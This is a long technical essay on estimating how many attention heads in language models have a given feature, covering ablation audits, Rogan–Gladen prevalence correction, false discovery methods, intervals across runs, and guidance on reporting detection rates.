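The average estimated share of inactive heads ranges from 4.6% to 21.4%, depending on the score and the questions. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the averages were 6.9% and 14.5%. The scores also select different heads. When each flagged about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the two most similar lists shared 58% of their combined heads.

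The comparison somewhat favours the new scores, because the team picked the best of 11 for each model after seeing the results. This probably made little difference. For three models, the paper also reports relative average output by itself, which averages 8.6%, compared with 9.1% for the best score and 2.6% for first-token attention. The cut-off for relative average output also needs less adjustment between datasets. To flag 15% of heads in the chat version of OLMo-2, the cut-off for first-token attention had to be 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, while the cut-off for relative average output was 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA.

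Sandoval-Segura and colleagues consider 12% conservative because the other two benchmarks gave higher figures, but models may need fewer heads for those benchmarks. PIQA prompts have two answer choices and no worked examples, while each MMLU prompt has four answer choices and five examples, and runs to about 3,000 tokens. The 12% is an average over questions, and different heads may be inactive on different questions, so it doesn't mean that 12% of heads are always inactive. Removing an active head may also not reduce accuracy if other heads compensate. The figure is best read as the share of heads that these models can do without on a typical MMLU question, given a tolerance of 1%.

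### Auditing a count

A researcher can use ablation to check a reported count without testing every head in the model:

1. Choose a task that requires the feature and one that doesn't, with new prompts for both. Measure log-probability instead of accuracy, which can't fall below zero and may hide small changes near 100%.
2. Check that the code changes only the chosen head's output, before the layer mixes the heads together.
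3. Draw 30 flagged heads at random, not the top 30, and another 30 from those just below the cut-off. For each, find several low-scoring control heads in the same layer with outputs of similar size.
4. Mean-ablate each head separately, and repeat with resample ablation to see whether the result depends on the method.
5. Ablate random groups of 5, 10, 20 and more from each set, with control groups of the same size, until performance on the task falls.
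6. Remove enough flagged heads to weaken performance slightly, then test the sampled heads and their controls individually again. This can reveal heads whose loss the intact model would make up for.

The audit needs to include heads just below the cut-off. If intervening on 18 of 30 sampled flagged heads does clearly more damage than intervening on their controls, the same is probably true of between about 42% and 75% of all flagged heads. But if it is also true of 16 of the 30 heads just below the cut-off, the cut-off doesn't separate heads that matter from heads that don't.

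| Flagged heads | Heads just below the cut-off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More damage than controls | No more than controls | The cut-off is in a reasonable place |
| More damage than controls | More damage than controls | The cut-off is too high and the count too low |
| Only a few do more damage | No more than controls | The cut-off is too low and the count too high |
| Damage only in large groups | Any result | The heads are redundant, and single ablations can't settle the count |

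If ablating flagged heads does no more damage than ablating controls, even in large groups, the task probably doesn't depend on them, and moving the cut-off won't help. If ablating them damages an unrelated task just as much as the original one, they may be important for many tasks, like the heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

The audit is quick for small models. Huang ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and ran the control comparisons in 199 seconds on a computer without a graphics processor. Larger models take longer, but the audit needs only a sample of their heads.

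## Estimating how common the feature is from the number of flagged heads

A sweep that flags 102 of 1,024 heads gives a flagged share of 10.0%. Some of the 102 may be false positives, and the sweep may have missed other heads that do have the feature. A researcher who has measured both error rates can correct for this by solving the accounting identity for prevalence. Regrouping its terms gives

flagged share = false positive rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

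and therefore

**prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)**

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening for disease. If the sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%, the estimate for the 102 flagged heads is 0.0496 / 0.75, or 6.6%, which is about 68 heads. This matches the flagged count, since 80% of 68 heads is about 54 and 5% of the other 956 is about 48, which adds up to 102.

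| False positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Heads with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6% | 68 |
| 8% | 2.7% | 28 |
| 10% | −0.1% | −1 |
| 12% | −3.0% | −31 |

Raising the false positive rate by three percentage points lowers the estimate from 68 heads to 28. Lowering the sensitivity from 80% to 70% changes the estimate much less, from 68 to 78, because the feature is rare.

### Estimates below zero

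A negative estimate means the sweep flagged fewer heads than false positives alone should have produced, which can happen by chance. In *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey of COVID-19 antibodies among North Carolina residents without symptoms, in which the share of positive tests was below the estimated false positive rate. They set the negative estimate to zero, as researchers usually do.

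A clearly negative estimate suggests that one of the rates is wrong. With a false positive rate of 12% and no heads with the feature, a sweep would flag 123 heads on average, and if the heads were independent, it would flag 102 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. A count that low is a reason to suspect the null distribution, perhaps because the control prompts contain something that raises the scores. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, recommend excluding combinations of error rates that could not have produced the observed share.

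A paper that reports zero should also give the upper end of the interval, since several dozen heads may still have the feature. Researchers who average over models should keep the negative estimates until after averaging. If no head in any model has the feature and each estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, changing the negative estimates to zero before averaging gives a mean of about 0.4%.

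### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

The error rates are themselves estimates. Edwards and colleagues give Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance of the corrected prevalence, which has one term for each source of uncertainty:

variance = [s(1 − s)/n + p²·a(1 − a)/m + (1 − p)²·b(1 − b)/r] / (a − b)²

Here, s is the flagged share of n heads, and p is the estimated prevalence. The sensitivity, a, is estimated from m heads with the feature, and the false positive rate, b, from r heads without it. The table applies the formula to the estimate of 68 heads, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%.

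| Evidence for the error rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Both known exactly | 43 to 93 heads |
| 50 heads with the feature, 2,000 without | 38 to 97 |
| 50 heads with the feature, 200 without | 21 to 115 |
| 500 heads with the feature, 200 without | 22 to 114 |

Using ten times as many heads without the feature narrows the interval by more than a third, while using ten times as many heads with it hardly narrows the interval at all. This is because the formula multiplies the term for heads with the feature by the square of the prevalence, which is small. For a rare feature, researchers should therefore put most of their effort into estimating the null distribution.

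A study of HIV among pregnant women in East Africa shows how wide the interval can get. Edwards and colleagues report that 12 of 225 rapid tests were positive, or 5.3%. Another study had found that the test detects 94.1% of infections and gives a false positive for 3.1% of uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from below zero to almost 10%. The false positive rate came from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive, and the uncertainty in that rate accounts for about four fifths of the variance.

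In another medical example, from *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), the interval for prevalence widens from 1.11–1.97% to 0.20–3.50% after allowing for the test's errors. Intervals that allow for these errors can still mislead. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it assumes a normal distribution. When the counts are small, simulating the uncertainty in all three quantities is safer.

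### Where the sensitivity comes from

Epidemiologists can measure an antibody test's sensitivity on blood from patients whose infection another test has confirmed, and its false positive rate on blood samples taken before the disease existed. Researchers who study attention heads can use control prompts to measure the false positive rate, but they rarely have heads already confirmed to have the feature. They can get some in three ways.

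The researcher can estimate sensitivity by planting the feature. In the calendar example, planting a yearly wave with the same variance as the noise gave a sensitivity of 72%. For a wave with half that variance, the sensitivity is 42%. If the sweep had flagged 102 heads and the false positive rate were 4.4%, as in that example, the corrected count would be 84 with the stronger wave and 153 with the weaker one. The researcher therefore needs to know how strong the feature is in real heads, which is hard to learn without first finding heads that have it.

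Researchers can also estimate sensitivity using heads that earlier researchers identified by hand. These are usually the clearest cases, so sensitivity for ordinary cases is probably lower. If the earlier researchers used the same score to find the heads, the estimate is circular, because they would have found only heads that score highly.

The third way is to check a random sample of heads using evidence other than the score. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used 200 labelled add-ons to check its automatic detector. The detector found 52 of the 63 flawed add-ons and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. Correcting for these errors changed the estimated share of flawed add-ons only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the misses and false positives nearly cancelled out.

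For attention heads, an audit could use ablation to check for the feature. Suppose it confirms 25 of 50 flagged heads and 2 of 100 heads drawn at random from all those below the cut-off. Scaling up gives 51 of the 102 flagged heads and about 18 of the 922 others, or about 69 of all 1,024 heads. The sensitivity is then 51/69, or 74%. This method estimates prevalence directly, without the Rogan–Gladen formula.

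The estimate is imprecise because it relies on only two heads found below the cut-off. The 95% interval for 2 out of 100 is 0.2% to 7.0%, which corresponds to between 2 and 65 heads with the feature below the cut-off, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 96%. Sampling only heads just below the cut-off, as in the ablation audit described earlier, is a good way to check the cut-off's position, but it would underestimate sensitivity because those heads are more likely to have the feature than heads far below.

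### Retrieval heads that the standard score misses

Sensitivity also depends on how broadly the researcher defines the feature. The standard retrieval score gives credit to a head only when it attends to the same token the model is writing. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, point out that a head can retrieve information without copying a word. In their example, the standard score gives no credit to a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" in the text and raises the probability of "Yuki", the correct answer.

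Their alternative score measures how much the head contributes to the answer. For each position in the text, it multiplies the head's attention by how strongly the vector the head would write from that position favours the correct token. It then adds up these products over the relevant passage and subtracts the average total for an equally long stretch of other text. A head that attends strongly to the passage but writes something irrelevant scores about zero.

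They tested both scores on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which finding the answer requires understanding the passage rather than matching words. The highest standard score of any head fell from 0.97 on the usual copying test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. With the conventional cut-off of 0.1, a researcher using NoLiMa would report that the model had no retrieval heads.

Gema and colleagues tested which heads mattered by replacing the queries of the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B with their averages, so that these heads attended without regard to the text. They then measured how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones.

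| Heads altered in Qwen3-8B | Overlap with correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 50 by the standard score, from copying tests | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by the standard score, from NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Top 50 by attention alone, comparing the passage with other text | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by the new score | 0.000 |

The standard score misses heads that matter for these questions. Much of the new score's improvement comes from comparing the passage with the rest of the text, since a score that uses only attention also does much better than the standard score when it includes that comparison. In Gemma-3-27B, altering the 20 or 50 heads chosen by attention alone did more damage than altering the same number chosen by the new score.

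The experiment doesn't show how many heads the standard score misses, because the new score ranks heads without a cut-off, and altering 50 heads together doesn't show that each one retrieves. When Gema and colleagues tested heads individually in two models, by restoring each head's normal activity in a run without the passage, only two or three of the ten most effective heads were also in the new score's top ten. They therefore describe their top heads as important collectively rather than individually. A researcher also couldn't just add the heads from both scores, because altering the new score's top heads harmed literal copying too in five of the six models.

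The missed heads could still change a prevalence estimate a lot. Suppose that half of all retrieval heads work without copying, and that the standard score flags only 5% of these, the same rate as for heads that don't retrieve. If it flags 80% of the copying heads, its overall sensitivity is 42.5%. For 102 flagged heads, the estimated number of retrieval heads is then 135 instead of 68. The estimate of 68 would still be right for heads that copy, so the paper has to define which kind of retrieval it is counting.

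### Estimates without a cut-off

Researchers can also estimate how many heads differ from the null without deciding which ones do. Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, used the fact that the p-values of tests with no effect are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them are above 0.5. Tests with a real effect mostly have small p-values. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 therefore gives an estimate of how many tests have no effect. More generally,

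share without an effect = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) × number of tests)

where λ is 0.5 in this case. If 470 of 1,024 heads have p-values above 0.5, about 940 have no effect. The other 84, or 8.2%, have some effect.

Some heads with a weak effect also have p-values above 0.5, and the formula counts each as two heads without an effect. This makes the estimated share with an effect too low on average. As *Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons* explains, a higher λ reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier because it uses fewer p-values. With 1,024 independent heads and no effects, the standard error is 32 heads at a λ of 0.5 and 64 heads at 0.8. Even at 0.5, the 95% interval for the example is about 2% to 14%, and it would be wider if heads in the same layer had similar scores.

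#### Efron's two groups

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, treats the scores as a mixture of two groups, those with an effect and those without. The scores are z-values, which have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one when there is no effect. The probability that a case with score z has no effect is

(share without an effect × density of null scores at z) / density of all scores at z

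Efron calls this the local false discovery rate. In a comparison of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer, 17 genes had z-values between 3.1 and 3.3. Only 2.68 genes without an effect should fall in that range, so about 16% of the 17 are probably false positives.

Efron estimated that 7% of the genes, or about 422, differed between the two groups of men, but he could name only 51 with a local false discovery rate of 20% or less. He expected a repeat of the study to produce a list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first. Similarly, a sweep could provide good evidence that several hundred heads have an effect while identifying only a few dozen of them.

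All these estimates depend on the null distribution. Efron suggests checking it against the data by fitting a normal curve to the scores near zero, most of which should come from cases without an effect. In one breast cancer study, the fitted curve was wider than the standard normal curve, and using it reduced the number of genes that passed a Benjamini–Hochberg test from 107 to zero. In an HIV study, the fitted curve was narrower, and the number rose from 22 to 180. Shuffling the data might not reveal such problems, because it doesn't reproduce the effects of unmeasured differences between patients.

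Efron's method assumes that at least 90% of cases have no effect, which is doubtful for many sweeps. In Saha Roy's study of diagnosis codes, 61% of heads had a significant effect, so a curve fitted to the middle of the distribution would have included many heads with real effects.

#### Why "some effect" is not "has the feature"

A head has some effect in this sense if its scores differ from the null by any amount and for any reason, such as the wording of the prompts.

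Some heads may have an effect in the opposite direction. With two-sided p-values, Storey's method would count both the 429 heads with a positive effect in Saha Roy's study and the 546 with a negative one. With one-sided p-values, the negative heads would have p-values close to 1. If the p-values of the remaining 625 of the 1,600 heads were split evenly around 0.5, the method would estimate that −7% of heads have a positive effect, although 27% had tested positive.

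Efron gives an artificial example in which no effect is exactly zero, so the literal share of cases with an effect is 100%. In 90% of cases, the true effects are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the other 10%, they are scattered around 2.5. Storey's method, with a λ of 0.5 and the standard null distribution, would give 17%. Efron's fitted curve gives 7% because it treats small effects as part of the background. Someone interested in the separate group would want the answer 10%. Researchers therefore need to decide how large an effect counts before using any of these methods to estimate how many heads have the feature.

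### Intervals for runs and models

The census of video models flagged 75 of 588 heads in one run and 26 of 588 in another that differed only in its random seed. The simple binomial 95% intervals for these shares, about 10% to 16% and 3% to 6%, don't overlap.

A binomial interval treats each head as an independent draw with a fixed chance of being selected. But training can raise or lower the scores of many heads together, so we can't use the heads within one run to estimate how much the share varies between runs. A third run had 23 selected heads. The standard deviation of the three counts is 29 heads, but it would be about 6 if the heads were independent. Pooling all 1,764 heads would give a share of 7.0% and an interval of about 6% to 8%, which contains none of the three observed shares (3.9%, 4.4% and 12.8%).

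If each run counts as one observation, the average is still 7.0%, but the usual 95% interval for an average of three values is −5% to 19%. Three runs are too few to estimate the average well, so reporting all three shares is more informative.

With more runs, a researcher can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recomputes the estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides a good example. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and corrected the share of similar pairs with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Each of its 10,000 bootstrap rounds resampled 82 papers, keeping all the pairs from each paper together. Each round also drew a new sensitivity and false positive rate, to account for the uncertainty from having a limited number of labelled pairs. A researcher studying attention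 heads would resample whole training runs in the same way.

The bootstrap in that study assumes that all pairs have the same error rates. For heads, the false positive rate may differ between runs and models, so the researcher should measure it for each run and model and correct each share separately before combining them.

| Claim about | Unit of sampling | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| One trained model | Prompts, or whole templates | The share and an interval from resampling prompts |
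| One design and its training data | Training runs | The share in each run |
| Language models in general | Models, preferably unrelated | The share in each model, and the variation between runs if known |

In Bayram's counts of retrieval heads, the flagged shares in the four models range from 4.1% to 8.5% and average 6.2%. If the models were a random sample, the 95% interval for the average would be about 3% to 10%, and the share in a fifth model could be anywhere from zero to 14%. Published models aren't a random sample, so even this range may be too narrow. A paper could accurately report "4% to 9% of heads in the four models tested", but "about 6% of heads in language models" would suggest much more precision than the data support.

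### Heads with several jobs

All these methods assume that a head either has the feature or lacks it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles.

The team trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of each layer's heads. Each component has one section for each of the layer's 12 heads, and a section's relative length indicates how much that head contributes. For each of the 144 heads, the team listed the ten components to which it contributed the largest share, and one researcher looked at the text that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten components seemed closely related. The team counted the other 130 heads, or 90%, as having several roles.

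This figure depends on what counts as closely related, how many components are examined per head, and how well the researcher could interpret them. With five components per head instead of ten, more heads would probably seem to have a single role. In a separate check of randomly chosen components, the team could interpret about 80%. If the same were true of the top ten, and one uninterpretable component were enough to disqualify a head, only about 11% of heads (0.8 to the power of 10) would pass even if every head had a single role. This may exaggerate the problem, because some heads probably have components that are easier to interpret than those of other heads.

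Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed heads with a single role, and that ten related components don't prove that a head has only one role. "At least 90%" is therefore too strong, and they write "about 90%" in the main text. They checked one head by ablation, and it had the largest effect of the 12 heads in its layer both on copying digits from earlier in the text and on completing web addresses. This is good evidence that the head has two roles, but it doesn't test the classification of the other 129 heads.

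Whether a head has a given role can also depend on the prompts. The same study compared two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. When only the token just before the predicted one matched the earlier text, the first head had an induction score below 0.3 and the second about 0.7. With longer matches, the first head's score rose above 0.7. A sweep with a cut-off of 0.5 would therefore find one induction head with one-token matches and two with longer matches.

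When a feature comes in degrees, the sweep's error rates also depend on how the true scores are distributed. In the earlier example of noisy scores, 23 of 1,024 heads had true scores above 0.5 and the sweep flagged 81, with a sensitivity of 64% and a false positive rate of 6.6%. Suppose a researcher applies these rates to a second model, whose true scores are all 0.05 higher. That model has 68 heads above 0.5, and the sweep flags 148. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives 141 heads, about twice the true number. The estimate is too high because more heads in the second model have true scores just below the cut-off, where noise can easily push their measured scores above it.

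## Writing and reading a reported detection rate

Readers can correct a reported percentage for false positives and missed heads only if the paper includes the numbers they need. A full report of a sweep has ten items, most of which fit in a sentence or a table column.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Number of heads tested and excluded, and whether they are query or key-value heads | Excluding heads that didn't pass raises the percentage |
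| Exact score and prompts | Other versions of the score may pick out different heads |
| Cut-off, the reason for it, and when the researchers chose it | A cut-off chosen after seeing the scores may fit their noise |
| Flagged share under the null | This is the percentage to expect without the feature |
| Correction for multiple tests | A strict correction can make the percentage far too low |
| Flagged share at several cut-offs | The count may depend heavily on the exact cut-off |
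| Scores of all tested heads | Readers can look for a gap and apply their own cut-off |
| Count for each run and model | An average hides how much the counts vary |
| Result on new prompts | The prompts used for tuning give inflated results |
| Estimated prevalence with an interval | The flagged share includes false positives and omits missed heads |

Small changes to how heads are scored can replace about half the heads on the resulting list. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* varied three parts of a score for finding heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. Lists made from two random halves of the same data shared at least 96 of their top 100 heads. Changing the images left a median of 84 heads in common, changing the type of question left 55, and changing which tokens' attention counted left 49. Every list had 100 heads, so the reported percentage would have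 been the same each time.

Readers can tell what a count means from the reason for its cut-off. *From Interpretability to Performance* used a cut-off of 0.1, which gave 40 retrieval heads in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. In a pilot test on a separate benchmark, removing the top 30 to 50 heads weakened the model by about the right amount for the paper's training method, while removing more than 60 made performance collapse. Forty heads is therefore a good setting for that method, not an estimate of how many heads retrieve. When a cut-off has no such justification, researchers can repeat the analysis with other cut-offs, as Lin and colleagues did with the top 20, 50 and 100 heads.

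A percentage for a selected group also needs the percentage for all heads beside it. Pinier and colleagues found that, on average, 44.4% of the 20 most brain-like heads in each model had the attention profile that emphasises a new symbol, compared with 46.7% of all heads. Without the second figure, readers could mistake the first for evidence that the profile is especially common among brain-like heads.

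### One sweep, two reports

Suppose a researcher looks for heads that track quotations, meaning that they attend from the words inside a quotation to the opening quotation mark. The model has 1,024 heads in 32 layers. A short report might read:

> Quotation tracking is widespread, appearing in 10% of heads.

The 10% is 96 of 960 heads, a total that leaves out the 64 heads in the first two layers. The researcher chose the cut-off, an average attention of 0.20, after looking at the scores. On new prompts, 81 heads passed, including only 44 of the original 96. As a null, the researcher replaced each opening quotation mark with a comma and measured attention to the comma.

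| Cut-off | Heads above it on new prompts | Heads above it with commas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 197 (20.5%) | 160 (16.7%) |
| 0.15 | 123 (12.8%) | 86 (9.0%) |
| 0.20 | 81 (8.4%) | 48 (5.0%) |
| 0.30 | 32 (3.3%) | 9 (0.9%) |
| 0.40 | 18 (1.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 0.50 | 13 (1.4%) | 0 |

To estimate the sensitivity, the researcher planted the feature in the comma data of 40 heads, and 30 of them passed. A fuller report of the same sweep might read:

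> In the one model we tested, we estimate that about 5% of heads outside the first two layers attend specifically to opening quotation marks (95% interval 1.6% to 8.2%). On new prompts, 81 of 960 heads (8.4%) passed a cut-off chosen on other prompts, compared with 48 (5.0%) when we replaced the marks with commas. Sixteen heads (1.7%) passed a max-statistic correction, 12 of them in layers 14 to 17. We did not test whether the model uses these heads.

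The reported share changed from "10%" to "about 5%" because many heads attend to any punctuation mark in that position. With a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 5.0%, the Rogan–Gladen formula turns the flagged share of 8.4% into a prevalence of 4.9%, or 47 heads. The interval comes from the variance formula for the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which treats heads as independent.

"Heads" became "heads outside the first two layers" because the researcher knows nothing about the other 64. The share for the whole model could be anywhere from 4.6%, if none of those 64 heads tracks quotations, to 10.8%, if all of them do.

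The revision replaces "appearing in" with "attend specifically to" because the sweep measured only attention. The original wording suggests that these heads help the model keep track of quotations, and showing that would require an intervention.

The 16 heads that passed the correction are the best candidates for such a test. The researcher can list them by name, but listing the 81 would make little sense because more than half of them are probably false positives.

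### "Widespread", "sparse" and "universal"

"Widespread" could refer to heads, layers or models, so the writer should say which. If it refers to heads, the lower end of the prevalence interval should be high enough to justify the word, and 1.6% is too low. If it refers to layers, most layers should contain more flagged heads than expected under the null. The size of the effect matters too. In Saha Roy's study of diagnosis codes, most heads had a significant effect but a small minority accounted for most of the total effect, so "widespread" alone would have misled readers.

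Calling a feature "sparse" requires evidence that the sweep would have found more heads if they existed, because any feature looks sparse at a strict enough cut-off. The word is justified if the upper end of the prevalence interval is low, or if a few heads score far above the rest and the sweep has passed a positive control. In the quotation example, the interval's upper end is 8.2%, which might justify "a minority of heads". The scores fall off gradually, so they don't support a claim that the heads form a small, separate group.

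"Universal" is a claim about models. If a feature appears in all of n randomly chosen models, the share of models that lack it could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the 95% confidence level. This is 53% for four models and 16% for 17, and it takes 59 models to bring it below 5%. Bayram describes the direction of one effect as universal because zeroing the slow-rotating dimensions of retrieval heads reduced recall in all five models tested. Even if those five were a random sample, up to 45% of models could be exceptions. "In all five models tested" would be accurate.

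The writer also has to say what counts as the same feature in two models. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that it isn't clear when two models have the "same" circuit. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, part of an unsigned website on evaluating interpretability claims, recommends stating the matching criterion before testing the second model. Otherwise a researcher can almost always find some head that looks similar enough.

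### Comparing two models

Both models should receive the same prompts, which is difficult because they may split text into different numbers of tokens. Bayram wrote the texts without reference to any tokenizer and kept only those that fit every model's length limits.

Shares are fairer than counts when models have different numbers of heads. In Bayram's main run, OLMo-2-7B had 47% more retrieval heads than Qwen2.5-7B, but its share was only 13% higher because it has more heads in total.

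Each model also needs its own null. Suppose 8% of heads are flagged in each of two models, but the false positive rate is 5% in the first and 1% in the second. If the sensitivity is 75% in both, the estimated prevalence is 4.3% in the first model and 9.5% in the second.

Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* makes the same point about scores. In its example, GPT-2 small scores 0.78 and Pythia-160M scores 0.31 on a measure of how well part of a network tracks a variable. If untrained copies score 0.44 and 0.29, training accounts for 0.34 of the first score and only 0.02 of the second. (The page gives the first difference as 0.04, which doesn't match its own numbers.)

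Finally, a comparison should include the average difference in scores and a histogram for each model. As in the earlier example, "three times as many heads" and "0.05 higher on average" can describe the same change, and readers who see only the first will probably imagine a much bigger one. A difference between two models also means little if two training runs of the same model differ by the same amount, which happened in the census of video models.

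### Reading a paper that gives only a percentage

Suppose a paper says that 12% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B have some feature at p < 0.05, and little else. A reader can still learn something from this:

1. **Convert the percentage into a count.** Here it is 123 heads, if the researchers tested all of them. A paper may instead have tested only some layers or counted key-value heads.
2. **Estimate the false positives.** Multiplying 1,024 by 0.05 gives 51. If the paper gives a cut-off on R² instead of a significance level, the formula for noise derived earlier gives a rough rate. A flagged share close to the significance level is a warning sign.
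3. **Work out the lowest plausible prevalence.** If the test misses nothing, prevalence is (12 − 5) / (100 − 5), or 7.4%. If it misses half the heads with the feature, prevalence is 15.6%, so the reported 12% could be too high or too low.
4. **Look for a gap in the scores.** A histogram is best, but a table of the top heads may be enough. If many of the listed heads are just above the cut-off, a slightly different one would give a different percentage.
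5. **Look for choices made on the same data.** Signs include an unusual cut-off such as 0.45, unexplained exclusions, and several versions of the score. If the researchers counted heads that passed on any of three independent versions, noise alone would flag about 146 heads, more than the 123 they found.
6. **Check for a percentage set in advance.** A round figure such as 5% may simply mean that the researchers took the top 5% of heads.

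If a paper gives no significance level and no null, readers can learn from the percentage only what share of heads scored above some cut-off. They can ask the researchers for the scores of all heads, which would let them answer most of the remaining questions.

### Published advice on reporting

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which demonstrated false findings in a random network, sets out a general reporting procedure. Researchers should specify the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured the fit. They should then report how much the best explanation leaves unexplained and whether other explanations fit equally well. They should also report how much the result varies with seeds and analysis choices, how it compares with suitable nulls, and how far the claim extends.

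Following this advice for Balogh's head L1H11 would mean reporting that a plain exponential curve fits the data about as well as the Bloom filter formula does. The procedure is designed for single explanations, so a count of heads also needs a cut-off and a sensitivity. The paper exempts exploratory work and argues that the procedure adds little work, because many nulls need no retraining and researchers can reuse stored activations.

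Several proposals from 2026 go further:

- Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want the field to develop shared guidelines on a public platform where researchers can also post replications and negative results. Their draft rules include testing on random or complete data, reporting cases where the explanation fails, and running the method on null baselines.
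- Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, would require any paper with a causal claim to say so in the abstract, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what follows if they are wrong.
- *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes statistical guarantees for intervention experiments that remain valid when researchers check results and adjust their tests along the way.
- *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes a standard format for research outputs, so that AI agents can run the code and check the claims. It tried this on 30 outputs by humans and AI agents.

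None of these had become an accepted standard by November 2026, when the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still called for standard evaluation protocols and reporting practices.

The proposals differ in how strict they are. Lan and colleagues want minimal rules and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. Lin and Liu want conferences to add their requirements to submission checklists, but acknowledge that authors might respond with boilerplate. For sweeps, a number such as the flagged share under the null is harder to fill in as boilerplate than a statement of assumptions, because readers can easily check whether a paper reports it.

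Lin and Liu's survey is a useful example of how to report a count that depends on a rule. Two people judged whether each of 30 papers presented a performance measure as causal evidence without stating the necessary assumptions. Lin and Liu report that 19 papers did so if disagreements are resolved in the papers' favour, and 26 if they are resolved against them. They also report that none of the 30 papers had a section on these assumptions. This figure is less reliable because the two people saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which don't normally show whether the main text has such a section.

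Mechanistic Validity comes closest to addressing the problem of counting heads. It notes that researchers rarely report false positive rates, and it recommends giving the share of components thought to have the feature, because rare features lead to many false positives. But it exaggerates the danger when it warns that, with 12 relevant heads among 144, a score could rank a relevant head above an irrelevant one 90% of the time and yet more than 90% of the heads it flags could be irrelevant. With normally distributed scores, this would require a cut-off so low that it flagged about 120 of the 144 heads. With a cut-off that caught 80% of the relevant heads, the error rate would be lower but still high, at about 70% of the flagged heads.

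### Categories, rankings or continuous scores

Researchers disagree about whether to sort heads into types at all. Balogh divides heads in GPT-2 small into three Bloom filter heads, 11 previous-token heads and 16 induction heads, and emphasises that no head belongs to two groups. But assigning the same numbers of labels at random to the model's 144 heads would also produce no overlap about 14% of the time, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence that the types are distinct. Looser cut-offs might also have produced some overlap.

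Categories are easy to remember and test. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) calls a head "hierarchical" if it tracks a certain kind of bracket error in at least 80% of relevant sequences. It also reports that heads that met this cut-off on familiar data kept the label on a different kind of data 77% of the time.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defends using categories to grade the evidence for a claim. It argues that a score such as 0.73 suggests more precision than the evidence supports and hides important steps, such as the first successful intervention. This is reasonable for grading evidence, but it doesn't apply to attention scores, which are measurements that researchers can repeat. Labels can also be applied inconsistently. Mechanistic Validity's rules require an ablation before a claim counts as "causally suggestive", yet its *How to Write a Verdict Statement*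 gives that label, pending baselines, to an example with no ablation.

Ranking heads needs no cut-off, and the rankings can be very stable. Huang ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating them, and the rankings from two separate sets of examples correlated at 0.974. But the ranking can change with the score used. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) compares the top eight heads by its own score with the top eight by the usual needle test. It reports that the two groups share no heads in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Mistral-7B.

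Two scores can also agree overall but disagree at the top, where researchers look. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared two measures of how closely two heads are connected. Across all pairs of heads, the measures correlated at 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. Much of this drop is a side effect of the selection, which keeps pairs that are high on only one measure and discards pairs that are low on both. For two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.87, the same selection would lower the correlation to about 0.2.

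Other researchers keep the scores continuous. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) gives each head in a 410-million-parameter model an index of how consistently it attends to words that clarify an ambiguous one. Most heads score low and a handful score very high. The index averages five measures, each expressed in standard deviations from the model's own mean, so the average head scores zero in any model. The index can identify unusual heads but can't show that one model has more of the behaviour than another. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) replaces head types with positions in a continuous space, which it calculates from the heads' weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, heads that are closer together in this space tend to have more similar attention patterns.

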